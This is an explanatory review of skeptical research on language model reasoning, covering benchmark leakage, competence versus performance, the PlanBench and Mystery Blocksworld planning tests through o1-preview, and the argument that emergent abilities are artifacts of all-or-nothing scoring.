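# Skeptical Findings About Language Model Reasoning That Claimed Too Much

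## What a skeptical finding can and cannot show

Since 2022, several well-known studies have argued that language models cannot plan, do not really reason, or do not gain new abilities as suddenly as they seem to. Many of the measurements were sound, but some of the conclusions went beyond what the measurements supported. Other researchers later narrowed or rebutted those conclusions, or showed that they did not hold for newer models. Some of the rebuttals also claimed too much. Understanding these disputes requires a few technical terms and some care about what a failed test can prove.

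### Language models, benchmarks and reasoning models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. It then produces an answer one piece, or token, at a time, adding each token to the text from which it predicts the next. A token is often a word or part of one, and dividing text this way has odd effects. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a famous example, in which models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters inside them, so the mistake is more like failing to see the letters than failing to count them.

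A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) covers 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. On 27 of them, at least one of these companies' models had scored above 80%. Of the other 25, 15 had only come out in 2025.

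A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to write a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Such models became public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. On that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Readers of a skeptical study therefore need to know whether its models came before or after that date.

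### Why skeptical work is needed

A deflationary critique is a study or argument claiming that a model has less of an ability than it seems to, or none. The field needs such work because a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

One reason is leakage. Developers collect training text from the whole web, and test questions come along with it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: copies of the benchmark's own files, blog posts and worked solutions that discuss the questions, training exercises modelled on them, and developers who put the questions in on purpose to climb a ranking. The results can be blatant. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers tested four base models, meaning models that have not yet had the later training that makes them assistants. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered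 a test question and then went on to write out the next questions of the same test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of them was in its input. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. Two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less. (Scoring leaked questions as wrong is harsh, since a model might have solved some of them anyway, so 68.6 is better read as a floor.)

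Evidence that test problems leaked into a model's training data also does not show that the model can only recall answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark that had probably leaked. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models at the time showed little change. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have seen. The researchers kept their conclusion within what this evidence supports: an inflated score shows that a model is weaker than advertised, which does not establish that it only memorizes.

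Shortcuts are the other main worry. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) similarly define a machine's shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

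How often leading models take shortcuts depends on what counts as a shortcut. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge, tuned on human experts' verdicts, to examine solutions to hard science problems. Depending on the model, the judge flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers as reached by guessing, searching or similar means. In one example, the task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, looked for primes near 200,162 and multiplied candidates until a set matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory, but many engineers would call it a sensible way to find the primes. The finding is strong evidence that a right answer need not show the intended skill, but weaker evidence of how often models lack that skill.

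### Ability and performance

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a statement of the skeptics' case, rightly argues that a high score is weaker evidence of an ability because one can rarely rule out leakage. Inferring from a low score that a model lacks an ability requires the same caution, but people apply it less often.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how well it does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. They complain that researchers readily consider that a language model may pass a test without the competence it is meant to measure, but seldom that a model may fail despite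 having it.

A language model may fail a test because of how the test is given, even if it has the ability being tested. A group led by Yair Lakretz had compared people with language models on sentences that nest one clause inside another, and the people did better. The psychologist Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test itself. When given a few worked examples, models did as well as the people or better. A reasoning model that fails a problem can also solve it when researchers let it write for longer.

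This defence is risky because "the ability was there, but something got in the way" can excuse any failure. It is credible only when someone identifies the obstacle, removes it, and finds that the score goes up. Even then, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, one success does not prove a general ability, just as one failure does not disprove it.

### Three strengths of claim

Suppose a researcher gives a language model 100 multiplications, each of two eight-digit numbers, and marks three answers correct. Three conclusions are on offer, each stronger than the one before:

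1. This model failed this test.
2. It failed because it lacks the ability to multiply long numbers.
3. Models of this kind cannot have that ability.

A researcher needs a reliable measurement to say that the model failed. The answer key has to be right, and the grading program has to accept 1,000 and 1000 as the same number. The replies also have to be complete, not cut off by the output limit, which is the largest number of tokens the model may write in one reply. The report has to name the exact model and settings so that others can repeat the test.

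A researcher can say that the model lacks the ability only if the failure persists after the likely obstacles are removed. In arithmetic, this could mean letting the model write out its working or testing it on three-digit numbers. The wrong answers are also evidence. If the first and last digits are right and the middle is nonsense, the model is probably matching surface patterns, because those digits depend mostly on the first and last digits of the numbers in the question. If the working is right except for one carry, the model used the right method but made a mistake in carrying it out.

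Occasional slips alone can make a model fail most long multiplications. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit products and about as many additions, or roughly 130 steps. A model that carried out each step correctly 97.3% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole product right with probability 0.973^130, which is about 0.03. This matches the three in 100 in the example, even though the model's method is correct. Whether such a model "has the ability to multiply" depends on whether the ability includes execution, meaning carrying out the steps of a known procedure without error, or only finding the procedure, and a study's main claim is undefined unless it specifies which.

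No number of failed tests can show that models of a certain kind cannot multiply, because the claim covers models that nobody has built yet. The claim needs a definition of that kind and a mathematical proof, or at least a failure that persists across model sizes, training methods and serious attempts to fix it. Theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite proves that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once. The same work shows that every token of written working extends what the network can compute. The proven limit therefore applies to answering without written working, and anyone who omits that condition is making a different, unproven claim.

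In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They also trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. From these results and a theoretical argument about how errors accumulate, they concluded that transformers "could be inherently limited" on such many-step tasks.

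Later results justified the caution in "could." *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, published later the same year (2023), reported that a change in training method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, an even smaller and older model, from 2% to 96% on five-digit multiplication without written working. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) also traced the problem to training. A network that succeeds stores partial products and retrieves them later. Standard training does not produce this behavior, but also training the network to predict the running sum does. The network's design was therefore not the obstacle, at least for numbers of this length.

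A narrower weakness in arithmetic remains. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that by July 2026 most models solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any working, but the leading models still could not do five-digit ones that way. Models do much better with working, but it can take many tokens. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single difficult calculation.

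### Three fates of a critique

A skeptical finding can be wrong because the measurement was faulty. For several years, low scores on physics benchmarks suggested that models were poor at advanced physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the failures. In one, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 supposed errors to the questions or the grading. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction. The corrected score is somewhat inflated, since it covers 116 of the original 202 questions and the physicists looked for flaws only in questions that this model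 had failed on every attempt. Even so, the original score was plainly not a valid measure of the model's ability in physics.

A measurement can be valid while the conclusion drawn from it is too broad. This overreach usually means concluding that a kind of model cannot do something because the models tested did not do it. In the strawberry test, for example, models did miscount the r's in "strawberry". That result is evidence about how they handle spelling and tokens, but it does not support the conclusion that they cannot reason.

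Finally, later systems can make a general claim false even if its measurements were right when made. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) traces one example. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that small additions to a passage fooled the best reading-comprehension systems, though not people. By 2019 newer systems had halved the error rate on those altered passages. Jia and Liang were not at fault, but later authors kept citing the 2017 result without its date, as if it described current systems.

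A study can have more than one of these outcomes. A paper that concludes models cannot do a task only because the tested models did not do it is overreaching when it is published, even if no later model ever succeeds. As a safeguard, Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

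### The three cases

PlanBench, a set of planning tasks that researchers at Arizona State University first published in 2022, became a main support for the claim that language models cannot plan. Emergent abilities are those that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper from Stanford University, argued that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the models. In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes to find out how far the models' written working amounts to reasoning.

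## Planning tests from 2022 to 2024 and the claim that language models cannot plan

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Its simplest form, classical planning, involves no chance or hidden information. A problem consists of a start state, a goal, and a set of actions. The start state is a list of facts that are true at the beginning, and the goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. A plan solves the problem if every action's preconditions are true when that action is taken and the goal is true at the end.

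### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is the standard toy example. A hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
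| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |

Suppose block C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Someone who takes those two goals in order will unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack it on B. Now A is where it should be, but the hand cannot pick up B to put it on C, because A is in the way. A has to come off again. The shortest plan deals with B first:

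1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Planning is harder than listing sensible steps because one goal can get in the way of another like this. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 13 for three blocks to 501 for five and about 59 million for ten. But any Blocksworld problem can be solved without search by putting all the blocks on the table and then building each tower from the bottom up. Looking ahead is only necessary for finding the shortest plan. The best-known tests of language models accept any plan that works, so a model that had learned this method and followed it without mistakes would pass them.

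### PlanBench and its "Mystery" version

In 2022 many papers reported that language models could reason, often based on questions that needed only a step or two. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thought pattern matching could explain such scores. His group wanted a task that required a chain of steps and had answers a program could check. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) presented the resulting test, which later became PlanBench.

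A program generates random Blocksworld problems in PDDL, the formal language used by classical planners (conventional search programs for such problems), and another program translates each problem into English. The model receives the rules, usually a worked example, and a new problem. Its answer is translated back into PDDL, and a validator executes the plan step by step from the start state. The validator accepts any plan that reaches the goal, even if it differs from the reference solution, and rejects any plan with an illegal step. This scoring gives no partial credit, but it is reliable and avoids the kind of grading error that spoiled some physics benchmarks.

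Two of the seven original task types ask for a plan, either any valid one or the cheapest. The others test related skills:

- predicting what a sequence of actions will do;
- recognizing a goal in different wording;
- reusing part of an earlier plan;
- replanning after an unexpected change;
- applying a general pattern to a new problem.

The group also made an obfuscated task, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic but replaces the names with misleading words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast", "stack" becomes "overcome" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The first step of the example above would be to feast object C from object A, which is legal only if C craves A, C has province and there is harmony. Another version uses random strings as names. Drew McDermott had used renamed problems in the 1998 International Planning Competition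 to check that planners were not relying on knowledge of particular domains. A classical planner does equally well on the original and renamed problems because it does not use the meanings of the names.

### Results for GPT-3 and GPT-4

The first version of the 2022 paper tested only GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. It produced a valid plan for 3 of 500 problems, but it also did badly on problems that needed no planning. One task gave GPT-3 a problem with its solution, then the same problem with the goals in a different order, so it only had to repeat the plan. It did so correctly 387 times out of 500, and only 110 times when the repeated problem stated the goal more fully. A model that cannot reliably repeat a plan it has just read will fail a planning test whether or not it can plan, so GPT-3's score is weak evidence about its ability to plan.

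In an expanded version of the paper, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) added tests of two models. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 solved 25 of 500 problems, and BLOOM, an open model, solved 1 of 200. They also gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan.

The paper's title claimed more than its text did. Both versions say that the authors do not claim that no language model could ever reason well about actions and change. Kambhampati made the same point in an interview that The Next Web carried, saying the group was providing a benchmark "rather than take a magisterial negative stand".

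The follow-up paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), reached a firmer conclusion. Its February 2023 version reported an average success rate of about 3%. GPT-4 came out the next month, and a revised version of the paper included it. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems with a worked example and 210 without one. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved 37 with an example and 8 without. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages between cities, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems with an example.

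GPT-4's score fell to 26 of 600 with an example and 1 of 600 without one when the names were misleading, and to 12 and 0 when they were random. Its average over all the domains, including the renamed ones, was about 12%. The paper compares these scores with the human baseline and takes them as confirmation that "LLMs can't plan even in a simple common sense domain" without outside help. The scores show that the tested models usually failed, which does not establish that LLMs are unable to plan. The main evidence came from one company's models, and the best of them had just raised the Blocksworld score from 6% to about 35%.

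All-or-nothing scoring was not the main cause of the failures. Valmeekam and colleagues regraded GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under lenient rules that ignored every precondition and every fact that an action makes false. These rules allowed a hand to lift a block from the middle of a tower, for example. About 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal, so illegal moves were often not GPT-4's only error.

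The paper's interpretation of another experiment is harder to defend. The group fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, holding back a fifth of them for validation. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, none of which were among the 1,000, while the same model without this training had solved 6. The paper concludes that fine-tuning has "a limited impact". A score of 20% is poor, but it is about twenty times higher than before, after a small amount of training with default settings. The result gave no reason to think that 20% was a ceiling, and the natural next step would have been to try more data.

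### The argument from approximate retrieval

By early 2024, Kambhampati had built a general argument around these results. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) says that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". They rebuild a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of their training text, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. On this view, the mixing explains why models are inventive and why they make things up, and a correct plan is a lucky reconstruction of plans in the training text.

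PlanBench did not establish this premise, which is a theory about what next-word training produces. Training a network to predict text does not determine what method it learns. For example, networks that have learned long multiplication calculate the answer instead of recalling it.

Kambhampati used the renaming test as evidence that the theory fits planning. Changing the names should have made little difference if GPT-4 had worked out its plans from the rules, but should have ruined its performance if it was retrieving familiar text about blocks. GPT-4's performance did collapse. The drop was large, and it appeared again in every ordinary language model the group tested up to September 2024, which shows that the models' success depended on familiar names.

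The lower scores on Mystery do not show that the models were only retrieving, because a system that reasons with the help of meaning would also do worse when a misleading word like "attack" replaces "pick up". The group tested people only on ordinary Blocksworld, so nobody knows how far below 78% they would have fallen on Mystery. A later test is better evidence for Kambhampati's view. The group gave GPT-4 a full key for translating Mystery back into blocks, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. Language models translate well, so the strange words alone cannot explain the failure. GPT-4 apparently could not combine the translation with the planning.

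*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes a more abstract argument, based on computing time. A language model spends roughly the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question, and the paper concludes that such a system "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". The paper suggests asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. No program can settle every such question within a time limit fixed in advance, but the model answers a hard one yes or no as quickly as an easy one, so it must sometimes be guessing.

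This argument is sound for one-word answers. It applies much less to Blocksworld, where the model writes a plan over many tokens and can use the simple recipe instead of searching. Like the proven limit on transformers, it does not cover a model that writes out its working. Kambhampati and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they write that prompting for written steps, or training on step-by-step data, changes "the nature of the original prompt/training". The paper's title omits this condition, which is the most important one in the argument.

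Kambhampati and colleagues also deny that a model can fix its plans by checking them. One of their experiments supports this. GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color, and it was no better at recognizing a correct coloring than at producing one. Letting it criticize its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colorings and ended up with wrong ones. The experiment is good evidence about GPT-4, but the general claim that language models cannot check plans also relied on the retrieval theory.

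The case is weakest in its treatment of training. Kambhampati allows that more fine-tuning might improve a model's plans, but says this would only turn planning into "memory-based approximate retrieval" and would not show that the model can plan. He adds that his group's own limited experiments found no significant improvement, an odd description given that the number of problems solved rose from 6 to 122. If a model's failures show that it cannot plan and any improvement from training is put down to memory, it is hard to see which score could count against the claim. Researchers at Google DeepMind were more optimistic. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, June 2024) studied fine-tuning and giving models many worked examples in the prompt. It reported that fine-tuning on optimal plans helped, but still described planning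 as a difficult area for models.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati did not think that language models were useless for planning. The same position paper proposes using them as a source of ideas inside a larger system, which it calls LLM-Modulo:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. A set of outside critics checks it. Hard critics test correctness, and for a PDDL problem this can be the validator VAL. Soft critics judge style or preferences, and a language model can fill that role.
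3. If a hard critic objects, a controller collects the complaints and sends them back to the model, which tries again.
4. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it.

The guarantee comes entirely from the critics. As long as they and their description of the problem are right, the system accepts no faulty plan, however poor the model is. The system finds a plan only if the model eventually proposes a good one. Models can also help write the formal description of a problem, which is slow work for experts, and translate between formats.

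The group had tried a simple version in 2023. They took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed, had VAL point out the errors, and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50, after fewer than four rounds on average. It solved 35 of 50 in Logistics and 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld. The position paper describes Blocksworld performance as improving to 82%, which understates how well the method worked, because that rate covers only problems GPT-4 had already failed. If the rate held for all its failures, GPT-4 with VAL's feedback would solve about 88% of the full set.

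Feedback of this kind can help with planning, but it can also simply give a guesser more attempts. The Mystery result suggests that guessing was not enough and that GPT-4 needed to start from a fairly sensible plan, since the same feedback and number of rounds helped very little there. GPT-4's uncorrected Blocksworld plans were also useful as starting points for LPG, a classical planner that repairs flawed plans. When the group gave LPG these plans, it needed 8.9 search steps on average, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans saved no steps.

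### The test of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. About a week later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported the model's scores on PlanBench. "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. The table shows the higher of each model's scores with and without a worked example, and leaves out experiments with special prompts. Each set has 600 problems of three to five blocks.

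| Model | Blocksworld problems solved | Mystery Blocksworld problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

(GPT-3 was tested only with an example.) Before o1, ordinary language models had improved a great deal on the familiar version, but their Mystery scores had hardly moved, which was consistent with the retrieval theory. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The group worried that the Mystery wording might have leaked into its training data, so they made a new version with random strings. o1-preview solved 37.3% of those, while earlier models had scored close to zero. Retrieval alone does not easily explain this result, because strings invented for the test could not have been in any training text. The names still mattered a good deal,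 since o1-preview's score on the random-string version was less than half its score on ordinary problems with the same logic.

The group next tried 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. With ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. A constant error rate per step cannot explain so large a drop. If the plans in the original set averaged eight steps, a success rate of 97.8% would mean getting each step right about 99.7% of the time, and a model with that accuracy would complete 92% of 30-step plans. Either each step became harder as the towers grew, or something cut the model's reasoning short. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of reasoning tokens leveled off on harder problems and suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which may have lowered the score. The larger problems were also in PDDL,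 while the original 600 were in English, so the two sets differ in format as well as length.

One failed plan in the paper's appendix was nearly correct. The task is to rebuild a single tower of six blocks in a different order. The model correctly removes the top block and then the second, b. On its fourth step it puts b on block c, although two other blocks are still on top of c, so the validator has to reject the plan. If b goes on the table instead and the next two steps are removed, the result is a correct 20-step solution. The model had essentially found the solution but made one move too early. The paper does not sort the failures by type, so it is unclear how common such errors were.

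Good planners should also notice when no plan exists. For 100 problems the group added a condition that made the goal impossible, such as requiring c to be on d and d to be on c. The model correctly called 27 of them unsolvable. It returned an empty plan or just a dot for 19, which the group marked wrong, and gave an impossible plan for the other 54. With random names it recognized only 16%, and it wrongly called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. The prompt may partly explain these results, because it told the model to find a plan and provide nothing else in its answer. Those instructions leave no way to say that there is no plan, and an empty reply is arguably the closest thing to it, but the 54 impossible plans are still errors.

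o1-preview was also much more expensive to run, at $42.12 per 100 problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The group spent $1,897.55 on the o1 models in under a week. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem in the original set in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer, with guaranteed correctness. These are good reasons not to use o1-preview for stacking blocks, but they are irrelevant to whether it could plan, because the speed of a specialized program doesn't show how a general one reached its answer.

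### Whether reasoning models count as language models

The title of the o1 paper repeats the claim that language models cannot plan and adds the question of whether a new category of model can. Valmeekam and colleagues call earlier systems approximate retrievers and o1 an approximate reasoner, and treat the two as fundamentally different. The claim now applied only to language models without o1's new kind of training.

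There is a good case that this distinction was fair. OpenAI had drawn it first, restarting its numbering at 1 to mark the change. The footnote about step-by-step training also appeared before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so the exception was not invented to explain away a bad result. Even the February 2023 paper acknowledged that transformers trained directly on sequences of actions might do well. The computing-time argument also stops applying once a model can write out more steps for harder problems. The scores support the distinction too, since two years of larger ordinary models had barely changed the results on Mystery Blocksworld, and o1-preview changed them immediately.

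The other reading is that the group narrowed its claim after a model contradicted it. The group did not know how o1 worked, but its best guess was a version of GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, with reinforcement learning to improve its written reasoning. Kambhampati had said a few months earlier that further training of this kind only turns planning into retrieval. By that rule, o1-preview's success should not have counted as reasoning either. Calling o1 a different kind of system preserved the general claim, but the claim cannot be proved wrong if every model that succeeds is moved into another category.

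Later models made it harder to treat language models and reasoning models as separate kinds of machine. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) added tests of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek has published how it made R1. It gave its ordinary language model, V3, more training and kept the same network design. Both models write one token at a time, but they differ in what they have learned to do before answering.

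The distinction is therefore real, but it separates two ways of training and using a language model. The group was right that ordinary models up to mid-2024 planned poorly and relied heavily on familiar names, and that written working made a large difference once a model had learned to use it well. Their broader claim, reflected in the position paper's title, was that a system that predicts text token by token cannot plan by itself. That went beyond the evidence when they made it, and o1-preview was already a counterexample on small problems.

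Some later work still cites that position paper without the restriction. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) lists it among studies finding that models remain brittle at planning even as their reasoning methods improve, although the position paper's experiments predate the first public reasoning model. The 2026 paper also compared statistical models of how language models answer eight kinds of planning question, and found evidence for two distinct abilities rather than one. If that finding is right, the question of whether a particular model can plan may not have a single answer, which is a reason to make more specific claims.

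## The 2023 argument that sudden abilities come from the choice of metric

PlanBench marks a whole plan wrong if it contains one illegal step. This kind of all-or-nothing scoring is also central to the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow.

### The claim that abilities emerge

Developers often train a family of models that differ mainly in size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A model's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Loss falls so steadily as models grow that developers can forecast how well a large model will predict text before they train it.

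Scores on particular tasks can change much more abruptly than the loss. OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. Each kind had 2,000 random problems, and only exact answers counted. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues used the results for three-digit addition as an example of abrupt change. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared the loss to a seasonal average and performance on a single task to one day's weather, which varies far more.

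*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard account of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and which can't be predicted from those models' performance. In its graphs, scores stay near the level of random guessing up to some model size and then climb well above it. For example, on the arithmetic task from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion.

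Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. PaLM, a later Google model with much the same design but more parameters (540 billion), then beat chance.

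The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

The claim that models gain abilities suddenly has two parts, sharpness and unpredictability, and either can occur without the other. Ice melts sharply but predictably at 0 °C, while a share price can drift slowly to a level that nobody foresaw. The worrying case for AI safety is the combination, because a dangerous ability could then appear in a new model even though tests of the previous one had shown no sign of it.

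### How smooth progress can look like a jump

The best-known challenge to this claim is the one that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the models may improve smoothly while the score does not. The argument has four steps:

1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, the paper uses the formula loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one.
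2. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct token. So p = e^(−loss), and p rises smoothly toward 1.
3. Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. As with the steps of a long multiplication, if the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.
4. When L is large, p^L stays close to zero until p is fairly high and then climbs quickly. On a graph of accuracy against model size, that looks like a new ability.

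A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.5 produces a fully correct ten-token answer about 0.1% of the time. This rises to 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99. The first model already gets half the tokens right, but its score makes it look unable to do the task at all.

The next table shows all four steps for an invented family of models, in which making a model ten times larger cuts its loss per token to a quarter.

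| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Chance that all 10 tokens are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 0.202 | 0.00001% | 8.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.670 | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.905 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | 0.975 | 78% | 0.2 |

Someone who saw only the fourth column would probably say that the ability emerged between 10 and 100 billion parameters. The last column, for the same models, shows steady improvement, with the largest gain at the start. Its formula, L(1 − p), is linear in p, whereas p^L curves sharply.

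The formula is only approximate because it assumes that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. If a model's errors cluster in the same few answers, it gets more answers entirely right than p^L predicts. In the extreme case, a model with p = 0.9 would get 90% of ten-token answers right instead of 35%.

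The per-token accuracy p also falls when the problems get harder. The largest GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. If each digit counts as a token, that is roughly 93% accuracy per digit, which would give about 75% on four-digit additions and 70% on five-digit ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports scores of about 25% and 10%. So p^L can explain how the score on a fixed task changes as models grow, but it poorly predicts how one model will do on longer problems.

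### What Wei and colleagues had already considered

Parts of this explanation had already appeared in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which reported that the loss on the correct answer to arithmetic problems improved smoothly with model size. It also gives an example of smooth improvement accompanied by distinct stages of behavior. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger models mostly favored George Washington for both, and only the largest got both right.

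Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they judged this explanation incomplete, partly because many of the jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

The 2023 paper's answer is that a multiple-choice score gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct one of two options probabilities of 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. Their scores are 0, 0 and 1, even though the probability rises by 0.09 at the first step and only 0.02 at the second. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, goes from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24. Lower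 is better, so the Brier score improves a lot at the first step and a little at the second.

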